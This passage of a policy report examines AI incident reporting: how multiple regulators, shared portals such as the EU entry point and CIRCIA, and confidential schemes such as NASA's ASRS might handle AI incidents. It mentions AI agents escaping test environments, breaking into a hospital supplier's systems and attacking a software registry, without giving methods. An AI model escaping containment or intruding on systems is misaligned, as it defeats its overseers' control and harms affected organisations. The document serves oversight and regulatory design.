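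None of this proves that more authorities are always better. An agency that knows four others have received a report may assume that one of them is dealing with it. Two authorities that read the same thin summary will have the same gaps in their knowledge. The benefit depends on whether the authorities have different sources, powers or reasons to care, and on whether they talk to each other.

### How to isolate the effect of another regulator

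The evidence for the three claims is therefore very uneven. Duplication almost certainly costs firms something, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. There is fairly good evidence that fear of where a document will end up makes written findings less detailed, but private lawsuits seem to be a bigger cause than additional regulators. The claim that an additional regulator makes firms conceal incidents rests on a plausible theory and one ambiguous case. The statistical studies don't support it, but they didn't test it directly.

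A direct test would need to vary the number of regulators while holding everything else constant, and to count incidents without relying on firms' own reports. There are too few frontier developers for such a test. New York's and Illinois's laws will not help much, because they will apply to all the large developers on the same day, leaving no similar firms for comparison. Hospitals that use AI tools are a better subject because there are thousands of them.

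Researchers could recruit several hundred hospitals and randomly assign them to three groups. The trial would cover minor AI incidents and near misses that no law requires anyone to report.

| Group | Who receives a report | Forms to complete |
|---|---|---|
| A | One regulator that can impose penalties | One |
| B | The same regulator, plus a safety body that cannot impose penalties | Two |
| C | The same regulator, which passes a copy to a second regulator that can also impose penalties | One |

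Compared with group A, hospitals in group B have more paperwork but no greater risk of a penalty, while hospitals in group C have the same paperwork but a greater risk. If reporting fell only in group B, the paperwork would be the problem, and a shared form might solve it. If it fell only in group C, a shared form alone would not help, because those hospitals already have one.

Independent auditors would review the AI tools' logs and the patient-safety records from randomly selected weeks to find events the hospitals left out of their reports. They would count every event that met the trial's definition and record whether the hospital had reported it, how many days that took, how many items on a fixed list of facts the report contained, and whether the hospital's own staff had noticed the event. The last item would show whether a second regulator leads hospitals to stop looking for events,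 which a count of reports cannot show.

The auditors would have to keep the hospitals' names from both regulators. Otherwise the audit itself would raise the chance of discovery and make every group more candid than usual.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If hospitals in group A reported 60% of incidents, researchers would need about 390 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. The actual number needed would be higher, because incidents at the same hospital tend to resemble one another. Regulators might also refuse to take part, since group A would deprive one of them of reports it could otherwise see. And a hospital's decision about a minor error may not reliably predict what a frontier developer would do about an incident that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

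A cheaper study could use laws that already exist. American states began to require notice to the attorney general in different years, and ransomware gangs publish lists of victims that refuse to pay. For each state, researchers could compare the share of listed firms that reported their attacks before the law changed with the share that did so afterward. If, for example, the share fell from 60% to 58% in states that added the requirement but rose from 60% to 66% in states that did not, the extra requirement would appear to have reduced reporting by eight percentage points.

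This method would probably understate concealment, because a firm named on a gang's public list has little left to hide, while an AI developer may be the only one that knows its agent has escaped.

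## Can one report serve many authorities?

A single entry point lets a firm file one report that reaches every authority entitled to it. This would help a firm whose main problem is paperwork. A firm that fears several penalties would gain much less, and could be worse off if its report reaches regulators it would not otherwise have told. The effect depends on who receives a copy, when they receive it, and whether one filing meets the reporting requirements of every applicable law.

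### How a shared channel works

On Day 2 of the hospital example, the radiology company knows only that an intruder got in and that it has shut down its own system. A well-designed channel would handle its report in six steps:

1. The company fills in a common core of facts: who is reporting, whom to call, what happened and when, which countries it affected, and what the company has done so far.
2. It answers a few factual questions that determine which laws might apply. Could the intruder have seen personal data? Where do those people live? Did any medical service stop? Might an AI system have been involved? Each "yes" opens the extra questions that one law requires, and the others stay hidden.
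3. Routing rules match the answers to authorities. Data about people in Germany brings in a German data protection authority, and an interrupted medical service brings in the cybersecurity office.
4. The channel returns a dated acknowledgement that names each recipient and each reporting clock the filing has stopped.
5. When the company learns that the intruder copied 2,000 records and not 500, it corrects the figure once and every recipient gets the correction.
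6. The channel keeps a log of which authority received which version, and when. The company can use the log to prove that it reported, and a later inquiry can use it to find out who could have acted.

Most of this is ordinary software, but the fourth step requires legislation. A receipt from a website doesn't meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline unless the law treats filing there as filing with the data protection authority. The acknowledgement also has to specify which duty the filing meets, because a short warning on Day 2 would satisfy the 24-hour stage of NIS2 but not the fuller notification due two days later. The routing rules need to run again after each update, because a new fact can create a new duty.

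### The EU portal that governments turned down

The European Commission proposed a channel of this kind in November 2025, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus. (The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems, is a separate law.) The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run one portal for reports under five laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that firms could retrieve their earlier submissions and report by other means if the portal failed. The proposal would merge the reporting channels more than the rules. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that NIS2's triggers, required contents and deadlines would stay the same, and that the portal would forward each report to the national authorities.

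In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to a central portal in March 2026, arguing that it would add complexity to national systems that already worked. They wrote that firms trust their national response teams and that most operate in only one or a few member states. They wanted a website that tells firms where to report, and they wanted deadlines, templates and definitions aligned before anyone built a shared channel.

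The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the position would replace the EU portal with a national entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point. The position also includes provisions meant to make notifications more uniform and easier to send across borders.

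The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows how much this outline could leave to each government. The information point would help a firm identify its duties and direct it to the right national entry point, but could not accept or store a report. Every state would have to set up an entry point that "may" provide relevant functions, whereas an earlier version required at least one function from a list. A government could apparently comply without building a channel that routes one report to several authorities. States would also have to "endeavour" to make their systems interoperable. ENISA would write open-source software for them within 18 months, but they would not have to use it.

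The draft also changes little in the rules themselves. The Commission would report within six months on how the laws' definitions, thresholds and deadlines differ, and ENISA would then issue guidelines. One provision goes further by letting a manufacturer's report of a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as its NIS2 report if it contains the information NIS2 requires.

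Another change could make one report harder to reuse. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the Council presidency, describes an amendment under which firms would have to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. This would spare firms many minor reports, but the GDPR and NIS2, which now share a 72-hour deadline, would then have different ones.

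None of this is law. The Council, Parliament and Commission cannot start their negotiations (the trilogue) until Parliament has a position, which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) forecasts for February 2027. Parliament could still try to restore the central portal.

For AI incidents, the more serious gap is that neither version covers the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the Act to be included, along with a single template and aligned deadlines. Unless the Act is included, a developer would still report to the AI Office separately.

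### CIRCIA and the substantially similar report

The United States has tried to excuse firms from filing a second report when the first is sufficient. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022, will require organisations in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Poireault (2026), in *US*, cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply.

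The duties take effect only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, then missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) gives the next target as September. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November.

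CIRCIA excuses a firm from reporting to CISA if the firm must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. CISA and that agency must also have an agreement and a working way to share reports. Under the proposed rule, the other report must reach CISA by CIRCIA's deadline.

Defence contractors look like the best candidates for this exception. About 72,000 of them already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and Poireault notes that they form the largest sector-based group under CIRCIA, so a single agreement could prevent many duplicate reports. The SEC's rule is a poor fit because its four-business-day deadline starts only when a company decides an incident is material. Bank regulators require notice within 36 hours, which is fast enough, but they don't prescribe its contents, so many bank notices may contain too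 little information to qualify.

Under a separate provision, a federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA must make the reports it receives available to other appropriate federal agencies within the same time. These duties apply whether or not the exception does. A hospital could report a breach to the health department, which would forward it to CISA, and still have to file its own report with CISA because the first one came too late to qualify for the exception.

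Companies commenting on the proposed rule complained that it did little to harmonise CIRCIA with other requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing duties (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Outsiders can't yet check this, because the draft was not public as of October and it was unclear how far CISA had changed it, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

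### Three other ways to defer to another law

California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own reporting rule. The office must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to address catastrophic risk and has reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law.

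The federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California, so the state could keep its power to fine a developer but lose the report it would need to learn of a violation. The closest existing candidate for such a standard is the federal guidance on control incidents. It covers more kinds of event than SB 53 does, but its reporting channel is voluntary, which would be hard to call equivalent to a mandatory 15-day deadline.

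Article 73 of the EU's AI Act takes a narrower approach. If an AI system is a medical device, its manufacturer will report injuries under the device rules and file an AI Act report only for infringements of fundamental-rights law. A similar exception applies to some other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. Firms avoid reporting the same incident twice, but Article 73 doesn't require the sector regulator to send its reports to the AI authority. An official who counts AI injuries only from AI Act reports could miss most of those in medicine.

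Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several EU countries generally reports a breach to the data protection authority where it has its main establishment, and that lead authority then works with the others. But guidance from the European data protection authorities says a company with no establishment in the EU must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a legal representative in one of them. A small American AI firm could therefore have to file many more reports than a large rival with an office in Dublin.

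| Technique | What it saves the firm | Who gets the information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's EU portal | Separate filings under five laws | Every authority those laws name | Leaves out the AI Act; rules stay mostly different |
| Council's national entry points | Possibly the separate filings within one country | Depends on each government | A state may connect very little |
| CIRCIA's exception | A second federal report | The first agency, then CISA | Needs an agreement; state reports don't count |
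| SB 53's designation | The California report | Perhaps only the federal government | California may hear nothing |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Most of the AI report | The sector regulator | No automatic copy to the AI authority |
| GDPR lead authority | Notices to other EU data protection authorities | The lead authority, then the others concerned | Only for firms established in the EU |

Rules that excuse a duplicate report can save as much work as a shared portal, and they are cheaper to build. But they work only if somebody forwards the first report to the other authorities. CIRCIA's rule is the most carefully drafted on this point because it allows the exception only when a working arrangement for sharing is in place.

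### Drug reactions and bank failures

The EU has run a central reporting system for medicines since November 2017. A company that learns of a suspected side effect sends one electronic report to EudraVigilance, a database at the European Medicines Agency. The system checks the report, returns an acknowledgement, and forwards a copy to the national authority in the country where the side effect occurred. Companies have 15 days to report serious side effects and 90 days to report non-serious ones that occur in Europe. Before the change, they had to report to national authorities under rules that varied by country.

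The system shows that one channel can serve national authorities across Europe without taking away their access to reports, even at large volumes. It took in about 2 million reports in 2018, its first full year of central reporting, up from about 1.5 million in 2017. The increase isn't evidence that companies became more candid, because they now also had to send in non-serious European cases.

EudraVigilance also has a very short common core. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Everything else can follow in an update. An AI incident report might need to identify only a contact person, the AI system, what it did, and who or what it affected.

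The precedent is less encouraging about speed, because the EU took about seven years to switch to central reporting. It passed the law in 2010 but allowed the switch only after an independent audit confirmed that the database worked. The precedent also supports the six governments' case for aligning the rules first, because the EU gave companies common definitions and deadlines before a common reporting channel.

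Drug companies also have less to fear from a single report than AI developers do. Most medicines have side effects, so a report that a patient developed a rash doesn't suggest that the manufacturer broke the law, but a report that an AI agent broke into a hospital supplier's systems might well suggest that the agent's developer did. EudraVigilance is therefore good evidence that routing works, but it tells us less about whether firms would use a shared channel as readily when each recipient might punish them.

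The second precedent is a common reporting format with no shared channel for submitting reports. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) for cyberattacks and other operational failures at banks and similar firms. FIRE has roughly 100 items, about half of them optional, and covers the first notice, later updates and the final report. Each item has a standard definition and a machine-readable form, so a bank can prepare an answer once and send it to regulators in several countries.

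Regulators can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none. This made agreement easier, since no regulator had to give up a deadline or a threshold, but a bank benefits only where its regulators choose to take part. FIRE is too new to have results comparable to those of EudraVigilance, and the board planned to review experience with it in 2027. For AI, a shared format would be a sensible first step because authorities could adopt it without new legislation, as long as existing laws let them choose their forms.

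### Where a shared channel can go wrong

A shared form can be longer than the separate forms a company would otherwise fill in. Suppose eight authorities each ask 20 questions, of which 12 are common to all and 8 are unique to each authority. A company that reports to three of them now answers 60 questions. A shared form that includes every authority's questions, without repeats, would have 76. If the form shows only the questions its three authorities ask, the company answers 36.

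Each agency will have a reason to add one more field. In November 2026, CISA added questions about attackers' methods to its voluntary form to help it connect related attacks. That is a good use for the information, but a firm may not know the answers on the first day. Detailed questions should therefore wait for a later stage, and an agency that wants to add a question should have to name the decision the answer would inform.

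Different thresholds are harder to deal with. A channel can route a report, but it can't determine whether an agent's break-in was a "loss of control". It can at least collect facts, such as whether anybody was injured and whether the operator could have stopped the agent, instead of legal conclusions. Software could then settle the easy cases, and lawyers could decide the rest. Some thresholds differ for good reasons, though identical ones would be simpler. A privacy authority needs to know about leaked records, and a cybersecurity office may need to know about failed services, even when only one of the two has happened. A single low threshold would send both offices many reports they couldn't use. Commenters on CIRCIA already feared that its proposed definition would flood CISA with minor incidents.

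Authorities have less reason to set different deadlines. Few would be worse off if they all counted from the same event and required reports at the same stages, such as 24 hours, 72 hours and one month. An authority that did not need the first report could ignore it.

The six governments' most serious objection was about security. They warned that a central portal would gather information about the weaknesses of public and private organisations across 27 countries in one place, and that a failure could interrupt reporting everywhere. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held similarly sensitive information, the security plans of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they had taken any. Reports of AI incidents could be just as attractive to attackers, because some would explain how to get an agent past its safeguards.

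The Commission and ENISA discussed the portal's security with more than 150 officials at a workshop in February, a month before the six governments objected. They said at the workshop that the portal could technically accommodate different legal and national requirements, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the Commission's proposal, ENISA would generally have no access to the reports passing through the portal, and would have to pilot the portal before opening it. A portal could also encrypt each report for its recipients and delete its own copy after delivery, keeping only the log. Splitting the system into 27 national ones limits the damage from any single break-in, but gives attackers more systems to try, and some governments will protect theirs better than others.

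Outages are simpler to handle, because the law can count a report as on time if the firm tried to file it and then used a backup address. There should be a telephone line for emergencies in any case, because a hospital that has lost access to its scans can't wait for software to route its report.

The hardest problem is automatic delivery to regulators that can impose penalties. In the earlier calculation, a firm that would have reported to one lenient regulator stayed silent when its report also went to two others that offered no reduction in penalties. A portal that sends every report to all regulators could discourage reporting in the same way, even if it is very convenient to use.

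When a reporting duty is clear, the channel would deliver only what each authority is already entitled to, so an honest firm would lose nothing. But about half of the duties in the hospital example are unclear, and today a firm's lawyers can decide that an arguable duty doesn't apply. If software sends the report anyway, a cautious firm may describe the incident more vaguely to every recipient. Letting the firm choose the recipients would avoid this, but the firm could then leave out the regulator it fears most.

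A reasonable compromise would let the firm decline to report under a law that may not apply, but require it to log the reason. An authority that later learned of the incident could then check whether the reason was honest. The channel could also send the facts needed for an emergency immediately and hold the rest until each law's deadline. Firms would still fear penalties without assurances about how recipients will use the report, such as CIRCIA's limits on using reports as evidence in enforcement.

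### The hospital example, routed

Even with a perfect channel, the hospital example would produce three reports, because the radiology company knows about the intrusion, the hospital group about the injury, and the developer about the model. The table counts their first filings with public authorities once the New York and Illinois laws begin in January 2027. It includes arguable duties but leaves out notices to patients, disclosures to investors and medical-device reports.

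| Reporter | Separate filings | With a German national entry point | With one channel for all authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology company | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hospital group | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Developer | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 3 |

The Council's plan would save two filings out of 12, and only if Germany connected its cybersecurity office and data protection authorities to the same entry point. The Commission's portal would save the same two. It would save more than the Council's plan if the hospital group also had sites in France and Austria, because one filing could then reach authorities in all three countries. The developer would save nothing under either plan.

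CIRCIA would probably add filings. Large hospitals fall within the proposed rule, and the radiology company might too. Both would have to report to CISA within 72 hours, and their HIPAA reports couldn't replace the CISA report because HIPAA allows 60 days.

Timing also matters. The US health department has no right to the radiology company's report until Day 61. A channel that copied everything to everyone would deliver it by Day 4, when the company still thinks it is dealing with an unknown human intruder and may have the number of records wrong. The department might welcome the early warning, but the company would have to defend its first guesses to another regulator eight weeks sooner than the law requires. It would be better to hold the full report and send the department a short alert if patients are in danger.

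One channel for all of these authorities would need agreement between the EU, the US government and several states, which is unlikely soon. Starting with the three state AI laws would be much easier. They cover essentially the same events and mostly the same developers, and the California and New York forms require nearly the same few facts. Of the developer's five filings, one goes to the AI Office, one each to California and New York, and two to Illinois. If the three states accepted one form sent to one address, the four state filings would become one, leaving two in total. The combined filing would have to meet the shortest of the three deadlines, but New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours anyway.

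## What do confidential reporting schemes protect, and what do they cost?

Even the best shared channel sends reports to authorities that can punish the firm. A confidential reporting scheme instead sends them to a body that can't punish anyone and that shares the lessons without naming the source. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency, NASA, has run since 1976. Its methods would need substantial changes to suit AI developers.

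### Why the FAA gave its scheme to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

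The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme five months after the crash. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) waived discipline for everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, unless the violation involved an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to FAA headquarters, and people who wanted anonymity had to ask for it.

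Reynard, who directed ASRS in the 1990s, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others in aviation soon worried about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA asked NASA to take over because NASA had no power to punish anyone and its researchers wanted data on human error. ASRS opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings.

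This history suggests that a promise of leniency isn't enough to get people to report if the regulator holds reporters' names. The evidence is limited because the FAA's own scheme lasted less than a year and nobody ran the two schemes side by side. People kept reporting after the FAA narrowed the penalty waiver in 1979. Reynard thought a scheme might succeed without waiving penalties, but not without a ban on using reports against the people who wrote them.

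### How a report becomes a warning

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes most of the process:

1. A report arrives online, by post or as a copy from an airline's own reporting programme, and staff record the date.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the names still attached. The FAA receives both.
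3. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones need a full analysis.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a point.
5. Staff remove the names of people and companies and any other identifying details. They return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and the date, and keep no copy.
6. If the report describes a continuing hazard, ASRS sends a de-identified alert to an organisation that can fix it.
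7. The coded report enters a public database, and staff destroy the original.

After an ASRS alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. ASRS can't order such changes. In its first quarter, it sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies, 70 of which described action under way.

The analysts also can't check a report by contacting other people, so they rely on what the reporter tells them and on their own experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

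### What the penalty waiver covers

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may also learn of the violation in another way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar. In that case it will still waive the penalty under four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

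- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake and reports it to NASA the next day. The FAA can still put a violation on the pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. If the pilot had taken the same route deliberately to save time, the FAA could suspend the licence, but it still couldn't use the report as evidence.

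The word "inadvertent" covers less than many pilots might expect. Rotor & Wing International describes a 1982 appeals court decision, *Ferguson v. NTSB*, as the long-standing test. An airline captain had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming after failing to check the aircraft's position properly. The court reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice. It decided that the captain had made a choice. By the same reasoning, a developer that knowingly ran a dangerous test with weak isolation might not have acted inadvertently, even if it never meant the agent to escape.

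NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimated in 2025 that ASRS receives about 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward about 107,100 of these from their own programmes, so only 15% come directly from the people who wrote them. Most reports therefore depend on employees trusting their employer's programme as well as NASA. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter. Newer reports may describe more familiar hazards, or staff may be unable to follow up on as many of them.

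### Europe's airlines and America's railroads

The EU protects people who are required to report. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national aviation authority. People can report lesser events voluntarily. Each authority stores the reports without names and shares them through a European database that authorities in other countries can search.

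Employers may not penalise staff for reporting, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. With the same exceptions, member states may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only because someone reported it. This protection is narrower than the ASRS waiver, which still applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. National criminal law remains in force, so a prosecutor in one country might pursue a case that a prosecutor in another would not.

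Even so, the regulation is a useful precedent for overlapping authorities because it binds all the member states at once, whereas a single regulator could promise leniency only on its own behalf. The protection's effect on reporting is harder to judge because the regulation strengthened the duty to report at the same time.

The American railroads' Confidential Close Call Reporting System receives far fewer reports, about 4,000 a year. NASA removes the names, and a team of managers, union representatives and federal officials at each railroad then looks for causes and fixes. Participating railroads agree not to discipline workers for events they report under the rules, and the Federal Railroad Administration agrees not to penalise them.

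The government tested the scheme at four railroads, starting in 2007. A midterm evaluation at one site found that the railroad was moving about 31% more cars between incidents than before. The result is encouraging, but it compares one site with its own past, and a railroad willing to try the scheme may have been improving its safety in other ways.

The largest freight railroads have been reluctant to join a confidential reporting scheme. After a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all seven said they would take part. Talks then stalled, partly because the companies wanted to be able to discipline some workers who reported. Only two had begun limited trials by late 2024. AI developers might raise the same objection if a scheme protected an engineer whose carelessness had let an agent escape.

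### When a patient asks for the hospital's report

A confidential reporting scheme for American hospitals has conflicted with state law. Under a federal act of 2005, a hospital can send its analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and studies them. The act gives this material legal privilege, so patients who sue generally can't obtain it. The privilege doesn't cover medical records or information that the hospital keeps separately, and the act doesn't cancel state reporting duties. Disputes arise when a hospital puts its only report in the protected system and then finds that state law required the same information.

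*Tibbs v. Bunnell* concerned a woman who died after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital. Her estate wanted a report that a surgical nurse had written about the event. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that if state rules required the hospital to record information, it couldn't withhold that information by storing it in the protected system. The court softened this position in 2016, ruling that a judge can search a hospital's protected files for missing facts only if the hospital hasn't met its state reporting duties.

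Florida's voters had gone further in 2004 by giving patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*, the family of a woman with severe neurological injuries asked for such records. The hospital handed over some and claimed the federal privilege for the rest. Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family in 2017, holding that the privilege didn't cover reports that state law required the hospital to create or keep.

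The US Supreme Court declined to hear either case. In 2024, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Florida read the privilege more broadly, holding that it can cover a document the hospital also uses for other purposes. A Florida hospital may therefore have to guess which court will decide whether its report is privileged.

This uncertainty could discourage candour, but many hospitals take part anyway. In a 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. The survey did not measure whether their patients were safer.

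In 2016, the federal health department responded to this problem with guidance to keep the records that outside authorities require separate from the protected analysis. AI developers could likewise send a file of facts, such as when the agent broke in and whose records it copied, to every authority entitled to it, and send the engineers' discussion of why the safeguards failed only to the confidential scheme. Lawyers would have a reason to put as much as possible in the confidential file, so the law would need to list what belongs in the factual one.

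### Protecting a company is different from protecting a pilot

NASA notes that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. An AI engineer may also want to report a mistake, but usually has no government licence to lose. The engineer is more likely to fear the employer, so the protections in the European and railroad schemes would help more than the FAA's waiver. The company developing the AI faces different risks, including fines, lawsuits and the loss of customers.

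Aviation has a separate programme for companies, in which they give up confidentiality towards the regulator. If an airline reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation and agrees on a lasting fix, the FAA normally closes the case with a letter instead of a fine. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers aircraft manufacturers and holders of design approvals. The trade publication AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can refuse the deal and shut the company down if the disclosure casts doubt on whether the company is qualified to operate.

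The opposite risk is that the regulator is too accommodating. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but the airline flew the aircraft on 1,451 more flights before finishing the inspections. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. An AI programme of this kind would need someone who does not usually deal with the firm to check that the dangerous activity had stopped.

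Aviation's promises also work because one agency controls most of the penalties a pilot fears. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write that ASRS shields reporters from civil liability, but the FAA's circular waives only the FAA's own penalties. If only one of the eight authorities in the hospital example joined a confidential scheme, the developer would still have most of its reasons to keep quiet.

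Gailmard and colleagues propose combining mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI. Core developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other firms could report lesser ones voluntarily. A safe harbour would cover prompt and honest reports that don't reveal wilful negligence or misconduct. AI incidents would go through existing systems where possible, so a failure in an aircraft's AI would go to ASRS. Using existing systems seems sensible for AI in aircraft or medical devices, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose agent that escapes from a test, because that incident doesn't belong to an obvious industry.

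### Eight developers and no place to hide

De-identification works well when many people could have written the report. If each published detail fits about half of the remaining candidates, it takes about 17 details to single out one of 100,000 airline pilots, but only three to single out one of eight frontier developers. Any well-informed engineer might be able to name the firm from a report that an agent in training had attacked a software registry during a test by an outside laboratory.

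Removing those details would protect the firm, but another developer would need them to prevent the same failure. A scheme could instead publish reports in batches every six months, mix in cases from deployers and testing firms, and describe the weakness without recounting the incident. These measures would help, but a warning delayed by up to six months may be of little use.

It may be better to accept that people will guess who filed a report. The FAA's ban on using ASRS reports as evidence applies even when the agency already knows who committed a violation, as it often does. For frontier AI, most of the protection that pilots get from secrecy would probably have to come from legal limits on what authorities may do with a report.

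AI incidents also call for different evidence. ASRS was designed to learn why people made mistakes, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. An engineer can explain why a test environment was connected to the internet, but may not know why the agent tried to get out of it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that reports on compromised agents include execution logs, message histories and the agent's reads and writes to its own memory. The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the paper warns that a gradual compromise might go unnoticed for longer. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must record tool calls or changes to memory.

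If a confidential body for AI copied NASA's practice of destroying original reports, it could destroy the best evidence. The developer would have to be separately required to preserve its logs, and the body would need permission to examine them, which ASRS analysts have never had. Phoning an engineer, for example, wouldn't have settled the dispute over what OpenAI's agents were doing at RubyGems.

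Staffing could also be a problem. NASA can hire retired pilots and controllers, who know the work and no longer have an employer to protect. Frontier AI has few retired engineers, and many of the people who understand the latest systems work for the developers or hold shares in them.

### What confidentiality costs

Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. NASA's ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026. If reports of a particular error doubled the next month, pilots might be making it twice as often, or a newsletter might have reminded them to report it. NASA acknowledges that the reports are not a representative sample and that people sometimes treat them as one. NASA also tried to measure safety trends with a large survey of pilots, but *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) describes an outside review that advised against using the results to measure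 rates or trends.

Defenders reply that ASRS is meant to explain events, and that mandatory reports and radar can count them. AI developers may be able to both explain and count incidents, because they record most of what their agents do. Anthropic's review of its test runs, for instance, found about one incident per 47,000 runs. Gailmard and colleagues want reporting systems to collect usage figures, which are needed to calculate such rates. Without them, regulators can't tell whether a developer with five reports is safer than one with fifty, or more dangerous but with fewer users.

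Some people report mainly to protect themselves. Lawyers at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, recommend the reports "to anyone who will listen", partly because a report can save a pilot's licence (*NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*). This skews the database towards violations that pilots think someone else has noticed. But a self-interested report can still reveal a badly drawn chart, and the five-year condition keeps anyone from relying on the waiver repeatedly. Companies are a greater worry, because a large developer could have its legal department report every anomaly to claim protection.

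Keeping information from victims is harder to defend. ASRS mostly avoids the problem by excluding accidents, so its confidentiality doesn't disadvantage families whose relatives die in crashes. The hospital scheme covers events that have injured or killed patients, which is why disputes over it reach the courts. An AI scheme could follow aviation by protecting reports of near misses and excluding incidents that harm people outside the firm, but that would leave out some of the most instructive cases. A compromise would be to protect the analysis of a harmful incident but require the firm to tell the people affected what happened to them.

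Proving that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks is also difficult. ASRS contributed to changes including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. Reynard thought it reasonable to assume that the system had saved lives, but admitted that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen.

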